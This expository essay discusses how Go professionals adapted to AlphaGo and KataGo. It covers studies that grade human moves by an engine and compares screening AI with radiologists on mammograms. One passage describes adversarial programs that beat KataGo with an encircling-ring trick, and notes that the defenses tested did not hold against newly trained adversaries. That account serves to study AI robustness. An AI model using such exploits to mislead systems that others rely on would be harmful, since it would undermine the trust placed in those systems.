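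Master also kept invading corners at the 3-3 point early in the game, which professionals considered a bad move. Many games begin with a stone on a 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner, and the opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point. The invader usually gets a small, safe territory in the corner, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the center. Professionals thought the wall was worth more than the corner early in the game, when it could influence the whole board.

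The World of Chinese magazine reports that players at first thought AlphaGo had lost its mind, but after its 60 wins they could not stop praising its methods. The professional Xu Ying recalled that teachers would never let children invade at 3-3 as early as AlphaGo did. Yang Rong, a former captain of Ke's team, said that players had all tried moves like AlphaGo's when they were young, and that their teachers had scolded them for it. So people had thought of such moves, but their training discouraged them from finding out whether the moves worked.

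On May 23, 2017, in the first game of his match against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China, Ke played the 3-3 invasion on the seventh move. He said he was imitating AlphaGo to see how it would handle its own strategy. He lost by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but AlphaGo did not try to win by more, so the margin does not show that the game was close. Ke also lost the other two games.

Master was strong enough that it would presumably have won most of its games with an old-fashioned opening too, so its record did not prove that the early invasion was good. Professionals could examine the move more directly once they had strong engines of their own, which estimate the chance of winning (the win rate) for each candidate move. The first of these, Leela, came out in February 2017.

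### What changed the players' minds?

Professionals could have come to accept AlphaGo's moves because it kept winning, because they saw the moves prove useful later in a game, or because they understood the reasons for them. Their statements suggest that the wins usually persuaded them first.

Lee said move 37 changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought of as a machine that calculated probabilities. Google DeepMind quotes him as concluding, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." But AlphaGo had already beaten him the day before, which may have influenced how he judged the move. If an unknown amateur had played it, Lee might have taken it for a beginner's mistake.

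The order of events is clearer with the 3-3 invasion. Players ridiculed the move, then praised it after Master won 60 games, though no one had explained it to them in between. Ke had barely begun to learn why the program won when he wrote in January 2017, after his online losses, that people had spent thousands of years improving at Go and "the computer is telling us that it's all wrong".

Professionals reassessed some moves partly because they came to understand them. AlphaGo's 54th move in the first Wuzhen game shocked Ke, who said afterward that no human would have played it, but that he had since worked out why it was good. But by then he had good reason to assume that a strange move from AlphaGo deserved study. In January 2016, when the program had beaten only Fan, professionals were quicker to treat its odd moves as errors.

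These players had just lost in public, sometimes at events organized by AlphaGo's owner, so their testimony may have been generous. Go players also had a history of deferring to strong players. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. So when professionals adopt or abandon a move on the advice of a person or a program, that is weak evidence about its quality.

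### Corner sequences before and after 2017

Professional play in the corners changed abruptly. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and compared the standard corner patterns that players used before and after Leela's release. It defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

| Measure | Before Leela | After Leela |
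|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common post-AI pattern | About 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the year's four most common patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Concentration index | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |

Choi and colleagues calculated the concentration index by squaring each pattern's share and adding the results. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular patterns that would produce the same concentration. By this measure, professionals went from using the equivalent of about 200 patterns to about 20.

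The strongest players changed most. The ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8% of the patterns begun by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. In 2003 the corresponding figures were 4.02% and 2.48%. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players understand an engine's suggestions better, and that they have more to gain because no human can teach them. The figures fit both explanations, but they would also fit a simpler one, that top players spend more time memorizing what the engine recommends.

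Every professional gained access to engines at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group. But concentration had been stable for about 15 years before 2017, and no other obvious cause appeared that year, so AI is the likely explanation for the change.

It is harder to establish whether the new patterns are better. A joseki is supposed to leave both players with equal chances, and Choi and colleagues found that the new ones come closer to this. But they measured this by the winning probability that an AI program assigns after each move. Players had chosen the new patterns with the help of such programs, so the patterns were bound to do well by that measure. The case that they are better therefore rests on the programs' overwhelming superiority in actual games.

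The loss of variety also makes mistakes harder to find. When professionals played hundreds of different patterns, their results helped show which ones worked. If engines now share a mistaken preference and nearly everyone follows it, few games will test the alternative.

The effect of Go programs on human play looks smaller in Beheim's longer history, which covers 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and mainly tracks the first two moves. Variety in those moves was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and rose moderately when strong programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared.

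The two studies are compatible because they cover different parts of the game. Professionals still place their first stones much as they did before AlphaGo, but play differently once a fight begins in a corner. Beheim also points out that programs that learned Go without any human games arrived at many of the same openings as people. Since the programs had not copied these openings, the agreement is good evidence that players had got them roughly right over the centuries, so Ke went too far when he said that human play was all wrong.

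### Moves that players copy but cannot explain

*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Michelle Kim, MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes how professionals now train. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, studies KataGo's suggestions every day and tries to work out the reason for each. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that his moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. In 2026, he beat KataGo in a series with a two-stone head start.

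Even he does not understand all of them. The program shows a win rate beside each move but no explanation. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, had to start again when engines arrived: "The intuition I had built up over the years turned out to be wrong." She says learning from KataGo is less like reasoning through its moves than like developing a new gut feeling. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that top players can imitate the moves but cannot yet deduce the general principles behind them.

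This qualifies the explanation that top players adopted AI patterns because they understood them better. They may understand more than other professionals and still be copying much of what they play. A memorized corner sequence stops being useful when the opponent departs from it. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where they cannot prepare every reply and must judge for themselves. Other researchers have studied whether that judgment has improved, using an engine-based measure called the Decision Quality Index.

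Players can also use engines to check the opinions of human experts. Kim Chae-young used to think the top male players were invincible, but she learned from analyzing their games with AI that they make mistakes too. In 1996, a player who doubted Go Seigen's opinion of an opening could check it only against other people's opinions and an unclear record of results. Today that player could use a program stronger than any of those people, but would still have to accept much of its answer on trust.

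Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, objects to how copying engines' moves has changed the game. He learned Go as an art, he told Michelle Kim, and "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". Ke complained in 2021 that watching the same openings again and again was tiring and painful. Neither complaint implies that the engines' moves are bad. Lee calls the gap between himself and Shin the difference between heaven and earth, and takes Go as proof that people improve quickly when they understand and learn from AI, according to *알파고 이후 AI 고도화*, a Korean newspaper report (Jang, 2026). He objects because players once had to find good moves for themselves, which was his reason for playing.

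## Human Go decisions after AlphaGo, measured by machine

Professionals changed their openings after AlphaGo, but that alone does not show that they played better. Once researchers accepted that Go programs were stronger than any person, they could use a program to grade human moves, including moves played decades before the program existed. The grades are only as accurate as the program's judgment, which is harder to check now that the players being graded also train with it.

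### Scoring a move with KataGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, because people seem to learn from AI mainly in the early part of the game.

For each position, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, about 58 billion in all, and picked its own best move. It then estimated the win rate after that move and after the professional's. The Decision Quality Index (DQI) of the professional's move is

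DQI = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

Suppose KataGo gives Black a 48% chance of winning after its own choice and 44.5% after the move the professional played. The gap is 3.5 percentage points, so the professional's move scores 96.5%. The same move as KataGo's would score 100%.

The index measures reductions in the chance of winning, not lost points. A three-point mistake can lower that chance by many percentage points in an even game and by almost none in a game that is already decided. KataGo also calculates win rates as if both sides will continue about as well as it would, so they are not forecasts for the two human players.

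### Flat until 2016, then rising

Shin and colleagues took each player's median score for each year and estimated how scores differed from year to year, allowing for differences between players. The estimates are nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then climb steeply. Shin and colleagues had expected more progress before 2016. The quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly and fallen again during the 1980s. They suggest that players may have found better openings and then dropped them because they failed to recognize the openings' value.

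Because the calculation allows for differences between players, it mostly compares players with their own earlier selves. The average standard could therefore have risen during the 66 years when the line was flat, if each generation started out stronger than the last and then stayed at its level. For the same reason, the rise after 2016 is more convincing than a rise in a simple average would be. Stronger newcomers cannot explain it, because people who were already professionals improved.

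### Were new moves better moves?

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their collection. If someone had already played the same first nine moves but nobody had followed them with the same tenth, the tenth move was "novel". As the collection grows, novel moves should come later, because players have already tried more of the early sequences. After the programs arrived, novel moves suddenly came earlier. Corner play became less varied in the same period, but players can combine a few new corner patterns into whole-board sequences that nobody has played.

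A regression then estimated how a move's DQI depended on whether it came after the arrival of superhuman AI (0.598), whether it was novel (−0.608), and whether it was both (an additional 0.515). The coefficients are in percentage points, and adding them up gives the quality of each kind of move relative to an ordinary move before AI:

| Kind of move | Before AI | After AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
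| Ordinary | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

Before AI, moves that departed from known sequences were on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than ordinary moves. That gap later shrank to about 0.1 points, as the novel moves improved almost twice as much as ordinary ones.

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved.

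Novelty explains less of the improvement than the study's title suggests. Each game has one novel move, about one in 60 of the moves graded, so the novel moves themselves account for only about 3% of the total improvement. Every position after the novel move is also new, but the regression counts the moves in those positions as ordinary. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

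### Tests against memorization

Players could have raised their scores by memorizing KataGo's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

The researchers first removed every human move that matched KataGo's top choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves rose similarly after 2016, and memorizing KataGo's top choices could not have caused that rise. But KataGo's second choice is often almost as good as its first, and moves that players had memorized from its second choices would still be in the sample.

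The researchers divided the 60 moves into groups of ten. By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, so nobody could have memorized the best reply to the whole board. Quality still improved in moves 21 to 50, as well as in the first 20. It also improved in players' moves right after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorized sequence would no longer apply.

The other two tests concerned novelty. In one, Shin and colleagues counted only the novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and these still came earlier. For the other, they had a program play against itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the collection as if they predated AlphaGo's victory, and looked for novel moves again. Moves that people had copied from those games would no longer count as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

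These results make it very unlikely that professionals were only reciting whole openings. They are weaker evidence against memorization of shorter sequences. A memorized corner sequence can still work when the rest of the board is new, and players can also study how to punish common mistakes. A player who had memorized enough of these responses would pass most of the tests, and it is hard to draw a line between that kind of knowledge and understanding.

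### Fewer large mistakes, especially among the young

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar result over a shorter period. Its data, which predate Choi's study of corner patterns, cover 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in 25,033 major games from 2015 to 2019. The average is 30 moves per game, so most of each game is missing.

Before Leela's release, a professional's move left a winning chance that was, on average, 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterward the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Most of the gain came from avoiding serious mistakes. Players made 0.15 to 0.5 fewer moves per game that cut their winning chance by ten points or more, and their worst mistake of the game lowered it by four to seven points less than before.

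The improvement was largest early in the game and among younger players. Choi and colleagues argue that younger players are more open to the programs and better at using them. Young professionals may also have had more hours to study, or fewer old habits to unlearn. The larger gains in the opening could come from memorization or from understanding, since memorized moves are most useful there.

Choi and colleagues date the change from Leela's release, not from AlphaGo's victory. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had chosen, but a player with an open program can enter a different move and see how the win rate changes. KataGo later added an estimate of the score in points, which is how people judge a game. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, explained to Lantz in *go lives* how this helps with study. Morse might guess that a variation gains half a point, see that KataGo puts it three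 points lower, and revise the theory behind the guess.

This is a plausible reason for players to learn more from open programs than from watching AlphaGo, but the timing is not enough to confirm it, because Leela came out only weeks after Master's 60 wins, and Shin and colleagues treat the events of 2016 and 2017 as a single turning point.

### A yardstick that the players have studied

Both studies grade people by how close they come to a program, and people now learn from such programs. Suppose move A is the best in some common position, but KataGo mistakenly rates move B three percentage points higher. In 2015, half of professionals play A and half play B, so their average DQI is 98.5%. By 2021, they have all studied with KataGo and play B, so the average rises to 100% even though their play has got worse.

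Riis made a related objection to grading chess champions with Crafty, but those champions had not trained with Crafty, whereas Go players now learn from the kind of program that grades them. The memorization tests do not remove this problem, because they also use KataGo's win rates. According to Morse, Shin Jin-seo has sometimes judged a KataGo recommendation in his own games to be an error and preferred another move. If he is right, playing the better move would lower his DQI.

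KataGo is strong enough that such cases probably don't explain the whole rise, but it could still misjudge small differences between two good moves. Players would also score higher if they adopted a KataGo preference that is neither right nor wrong.

Game results provide a check that does not depend on KataGo. Choi and colleagues report that players whose moves improved by KataGo's measure were also more likely to win. If the measure captured only a style, a higher score would not help anyone win. But the link could come mainly from blunders that any strong player would recognize, so it supports the finding about large mistakes better than KataGo's finer preferences. Win rates among professionals also cannot show whether the whole profession has improved, because each win for one professional is a loss for another.

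Researchers can check KataGo against an exact answer in some late-game positions. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into separate areas. A solver works out the value of play in each area and combines the results to find a perfect move. On 22 difficult puzzles, all of which White could win by half a point, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with a search of 100 positions. When it played against the solver from a larger set of easier positions, it kept the win 90.8% of the time.

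More search did not reliably help. In one puzzle only one move won, but KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, and almost all of its search eventually went to a losing move. A professional who found the winning move would probably have scored below 100% on the DQI. But these are artificial puzzles with half a point at stake, while the DQI covers only the first 60 moves of a game, for which no solver exists. The puzzles prove that KataGo makes mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it misjudges an opening.

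A better test of human progress would have professionals play the same unchanged program every year. If the head start they needed to win half their games shrank, they would have improved by a measure that does not depend on how the program rates their moves. They might still learn its weaknesses, so the test would need several programs.

### Strategies that beat KataGo but not people

Some of KataGo's weaknesses are far worse than a half-point error, and researchers have trained programs called adversaries to find them. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes one that took a corner of the board and scattered a few easily captured stones outside it. The adversary won more than 99% of its games against KataGo playing without search, a setting at which KataGo would rank among the top 100 players in Europe. A mediocre human could beat the adversary. Some Go players dismissed its success as a technicality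 because it depended on scoring rules that did not remove the stray stones automatically.

A later strategy did not depend on the rules. As PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* explains, the attacker slowly surrounds a group of KataGo's stones with a large ring while playing elsewhere as a distraction, and KataGo does not respond even when the ring is nearly complete. According to Husna and Müller, adversaries by Wang and colleagues won more than 97% of games against KataGo running with some search. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and AI researcher, learned the method from a computer and used it to win 14 games without a computer's help during play. He also beat Leela Zero this way. He said a human opponent would easily have noticed the trap.

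These results make it harder to infer from a win that the winner is the better player. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. An Elo rating puts all players on a single scale, so it cannot represent this cycle. KataGo is superhuman at ordinary games against people trying to play well, but a person can still be right about a surrounded group when KataGo is wrong.

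KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. Morse says the best-known tricks no longer work, but expects that many others exist and that most would be harder for people to understand. Pelrine, Wang and others tested three defenses, including such retraining and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, which mostly found variations on the same ring. Retraining can correct known errors without showing that the program has learned the general rule.

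These attacks probably have little effect on the DQI, because professionals hardly ever build such rings against one another, and certainly not in the first 60 moves. They would matter much more to someone who relied on KataGo to evaluate a position that an opponent had designed to mislead it.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with a two-stone head start

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, playing with a two-stone handicap, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap.

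Normally Black plays first, and White receives around 7.5 points in compensation. In this match, Shin Jin-seo had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point, to prevent ties. Morse values this advantage at 18 to 18.5 points. The time limits also favored Shin. He had five hours plus 30 seconds per move in overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

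He resigned the first game on July 17 after 245 moves, according to the Korean report *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). In Morse's account, KataGo's strange third move led him to expect tricks, so he first played too cautiously and then started a fight he could not win.

In the second game he chose the "flying knife", a long, complicated corner sequence that fills much of the board. He had learned the correct replies from KataGo, so he got through it safely and left the program less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points. In the third game he avoided fighting and won by 11.5 points, as *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports. He did not use the ring trick in any game.

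Few people had expected him to win. FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of casual games against professionals with the same two-stone handicap, although they have only a minute per move. If Shin Jin-seo's chance had been 10% in each game, he would have won at least two of three with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about one time in 36. So the result suggests that his chance under these conditions was higher. Three games cannot say how much higher, since a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 9% to 99%.

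KataGo's estimate before the third game was also 99%, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. FineArt's record shows that such an estimate may mean little for a person. Human players can therefore have good reasons to choose moves that a program rates lower. Morse says Shin Jin-seo deliberately gave up part of his lead in the third game to simplify the position. Anyone who graded him by points lost would count some of those moves as mistakes, although they made the game easier for him to win.

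He finished that game only seven points worse off than he started, which is about the compensation that White would normally receive. Morse still doubts that he could have kept an even game close, because a player who is far ahead can avoid every fight, including those that a player who starts level would have to win. KataGo also ran without the setting that makes it play more aggressively when giving a handicap. The match is good evidence that the best human can hold an 18-point lead against a restricted KataGo, but no evidence that he could beat it on equal terms.

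The match also can't show how much professionals have improved since 2016, because nobody played the same match then. The sponsors hope to repeat it every year, but Morse reports that they plan to make KataGo stronger each time. The matches therefore wouldn't provide the fixed opponent that the DQI studies lack, and a change in the results would reflect the program's progress as well as the player's.

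## Breast cancer screening: settling disputes by what happened to the patient

Go professionals now train with the kind of program that researchers use to grade them, so a rise in their scores is hard to interpret. In breast cancer screening, researchers can compare a program with radiologists by finding out which women had cancer. They learn this from tissue samples and the women's health over the following years, not from another opinion about the X-ray.

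A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programs offer it to women without symptoms to find cancers early, when treatment is more successful. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Most other countries use two readers, and a further review called arbitration settles their disagreements.

### Biopsy and follow-up

If the readers see something suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests. These may include a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a sample of tissue for cancer. The result is still a human judgment, but it rests on much better evidence than an X-ray.

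Doctors cannot take a biopsy from every woman screened, so researchers wait to see whether cancer appears. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, counted a woman as free of cancer if none appeared within 24 months. If doctors diagnose a cancer between a negative screening and the next scheduled one, it is called an interval cancer, and researchers count it as a miss.

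This test is imprecise because it counts some interval cancers as misses even though they started growing after the mammogram and nobody could have seen them. A longer follow-up includes more of these, while a shorter one leaves out slow-growing cancers that were already visible. A fair comparison therefore uses the same follow-up period for the machine and the radiologists.

### Sensitivity and specificity among 10,000 women

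Suppose two radiologists screen 10,000 women, with results close to those of standard screening in a large Swedish trial:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 149 | 199 |
| Not recalled | 18 | 9,783 | 9,801 |
| Total | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall, here 50 / 68 ≈ 73.5%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall, here 9,783 / 9,932 ≈ 98.5%.

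Researchers need both sensitivity and specificity because cancer is rare. A reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99.3% of the women and have perfect specificity, but would find no cancers. A drop of one percentage point in specificity here would give 99 more women false alarms, more than the number who have cancer.

A program gives each mammogram a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it recalls the woman. A lower threshold finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. The program is clearly better than a reader if it does better on one measure and no worse on the other. If it does better on one but worse on the other, the comparison depends on how many false alarms people would accept to find one more cancer.

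### The machine alone against past readings

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) ran a Google program on old British and American mammograms and compared its decisions with those radiologists had made at the time. To find out who had cancer, they used 39 months of follow-up for the British women and 27 for the American women.

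In the American data, the program's false alarm rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the radiologists', and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. In the British data, its false alarm rate was 1.2 points lower than that of the first of the two readers, and its rate of missed cancers was 2.7 points lower. The study showed only that the program was not much worse than the British readers' joint decision.

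The program did not influence the women's care, so the radiologists' earlier decisions determined who had a biopsy. If a radiologist had recalled a woman with cancer, doctors would usually have found it within weeks. If the program would have recalled her but the radiologist had not, her cancer counted only if it came to light during follow-up. Otherwise, the program's recall was scored as a false alarm. This problem, known as selective labels, favored the radiologists.

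In the main published criticism, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020), Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected that McKinney and colleagues had not described their methods in enough detail or released their code, so other researchers could not rebuild the program and check the result. The objection did not show that the result was wrong, but without those details readers had to take much of it on trust.

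A larger study, again with researchers from Google, has since tested an updated version of the program. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with past readings for 115,973 women at five British screening services. For every 10,000 women, the program would have recalled 93 with cancer, compared with 75 for the first reader. It would also have recalled about 80 more women without cancer.

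The program compares less favorably with the services' final decisions, which came after both readers and any arbitration. The services recalled about 80 women with cancer per 10,000. The program flagged 13 more, but it also raised roughly 240 more false alarms. Kelly and colleagues still classed its specificity as "noninferior" because they had decided beforehand to accept a drop of up to five percentage points, or almost 500 more false alarms. They suggest that a stricter threshold could reduce the false alarms while still finding a competitive number of cancers.

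The program's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. Both figures are low because Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers that doctors found at the next routine screening, three years later. These made up 789 of the 2,001 cancers. The program's sensitivity was 91.3% for cancers found at the original screening. But that standard strongly favored the original readers, because it counted a cancer only if they had helped to find it.

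Good results on old mammograms may not carry over to new ones. Kelly and colleagues also ran the program at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. At first it marked 11% to 12% of women for recall, while the first human reader marked 4% to 5%. The researchers had set its threshold on mammograms from 2016, and the sites had since changed some of their X-ray equipment. The researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks.

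A fairer test of the machine alone also follows up the cases that only the machine flags. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists discussed these cases and could call the women back for further tests. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with an uncertainty range of 93% to 104%. This is good evidence that the machine found about as many cancers as the two radiologists, but not that it found more.

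### The MASAI trial: radiologists with AI against two radiologists

The Swedish trial behind the worked example is called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reported its final results for 105,915 women screened in 2021 and 2022. The trial randomly assigned about half of them to standard reading by two radiologists and the other half to AI-supported reading.

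In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90% of mammograms needed only one reader, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

MASAI therefore tested radiologists using AI, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read each mammogram and could disagree with the program. The trial does not show whether the radiologist or the program was right when they disagreed, or how much of the benefit came from the program's marks and how much from radiologists knowing that a case had a high score.

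Random assignment makes the comparison of the two reading methods more reliable than a study of old mammograms. The groups were alike at the start except for chance differences, and women recalled in either group had the same access to further tests. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together results from the trial's three reports:

| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
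|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 10,000 women | 50 | 64 |
| Interval cancers, per 10,000 women | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points with no loss of specificity. If the two methods were equally sensitive, a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time. The improvement was similar across age groups and levels of breast density.

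The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(82 + 93) ≈ 13, which is larger than the observed difference of 11.

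Gommers and colleagues had planned to accept AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and the result narrowly met that condition. The AI-supported group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or at least stage T2, generally larger than two centimeters (38 against 48), but each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

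Most of the gain in sensitivity did not come from the drop in interval cancers. If the AI-supported group had found its 64 cancers but still had 17.6 interval cancers per 10,000 women, its sensitivity would have been

64 / (64 + 17.6) ≈ 78.4%

which is about two-thirds of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 12 more cancers per 10,000 women in the AI-supported group than in the standard group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Some women in the standard group probably had similar cancers that nobody had found yet. Their cancers might appear at the next screening, many years later, or never.

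### What the machine marked on mammograms of missed cancers

Researchers can also return to the original mammograms of women who later had interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) did this for 119 women in Switzerland. Three radiologists independently reread the images. The researchers mixed in 90 normal mammograms so that the radiologists would not expect to find something every time. If any of the radiologists found a mammogram suspicious, all three discussed it.

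They would have recalled 37 of the 119 women, and saw no reason to recall the other 82. A program called ProFound AI rates its confidence that a mammogram shows cancer on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave scores of at least 50 to 19 of the 37 women and 11 of the 82. Subelack and colleagues take those 11 as a sign that the program can identify some cancers that radiologists cannot see.

Their own comparison figures give reason for doubt. The program gave scores of at least 50 to 11 of the 82 cases in which the radiologists saw nothing on rereading. That is 13.4%, the same rate as among women without cancer. The program gave high scores to 19 of the 37, a far higher rate, which suggests that it could catch cancers that radiologists overlooked but can recognize on a second look.

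Subelack and colleagues did not know where the later cancers were, so they could not check whether the program had marked the right place. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, knew the location of most of the cancers at two London centers. Google's program flagged 27% of the women who later had interval cancers, but only 16% when its mark also had to be in the right place. It would have recalled the other flagged women because of a mark in the wrong place, and tests of that area might not have found their cancers.

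Warren and colleagues also examined what happens when people make the final decision. They paired the program with the original first reader, and 22 readers working in pairs ruled on the cases that needed arbitration. The arbitrators could see the program's marks, but not its scores or any explanation. They overruled 2,307 of its false alarms, but also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. In 80 of these 93, the cancer had been found only between screenings or at the next one.

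The arbitrators were right in 96% of these decisions, but a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall count equally in that figure. Their mistakes were also understandable. Of the 84 women whose cancers the researchers could locate, the program marked only the wrong places in 36. In 20 others it marked the cancer but also something else. In 24 it marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still dismissed it. The arbitrators often had earlier mammograms to compare, which the program did not use.

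Arbitration removed most of the program's advantage. Before arbitration, the human reader and the program together flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Afterward, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The readers' caution prevented many false alarms, but it also meant that replacing one reader with the program did not lead to noticeably earlier detection.

In the Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 3% of mammograms that a program rated most suspicious included 19.0% of later interval cancers. This is over six times as many as a random 3% would include, so the program's scores contained information that the original readings had missed.

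The other study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The program got better at recognizing cancers that radiologists already found, but not those they missed, so a test limited to cancers found at screening would have shown only the improvement.

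### Overdiagnosis and the choice of outcome

A biopsy can confirm that a woman has cancer, but not that finding it helped her. Some cancers would never cause symptoms, either because they grow too slowly or because the woman dies of something else first. Detecting one of these is called overdiagnosis. The diagnosis is correct, but the woman may have surgery, radiation or drugs that she didn't need.

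*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) cites a British review that estimated that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer by about 20%, with overdiagnosis at 11% to 19%, depending on the method. The paper also gives estimates for a group of 1,000 women, in which screening saves 8 from dying of breast cancer, 4 are overdiagnosed, and 12 die of breast cancer anyway. Another 200 have further imaging or a biopsy for something harmless.

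Nobody can tell which 4 women were overdiagnosed, because once doctors have treated a cancer, they cannot observe what it would have done untreated. Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. If the extra cancers in MASAI's AI-supported group were early detections, similar cancers should eventually appear in the standard group and the totals should become equal. Any lasting difference is overdiagnosis. The comparison works only if both groups receive similar screening after the trial.

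Bertolaccini and colleagues think that detecting the extra cancers in MASAI was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This view has some support, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. But a small invasive cancer can also be an overdiagnosis, particularly in an older woman, so these characteristics do not establish a benefit.

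Sensitivity cannot settle it either, because it counts every confirmed cancer as a success. Two programs could each find 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than radiologists do, with one finding cancers that would have killed and the other finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms. If the dangerous cancers that the second program misses take longer than the follow-up period to appear, nobody counts them as misses, and the two programs have the same sensitivity.

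Counting deaths from breast cancer would distinguish the two programs, but it would ignore the harm of unnecessary treatment and the anxiety of false alarms. A woman who mainly wants to avoid dying of breast cancer may accept many more false alarms than one who mainly wants to avoid needless surgery. Biopsies and follow-up can show how often each outcome occurs, but researchers make a value judgment when they choose which outcomes to count and how much weight to give each.

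Researchers do not yet know how AI-supported reading affects deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three reports was designed to measure either. Researchers also do not know whether the extra detections will lead to fewer advanced cancers at later screenings.

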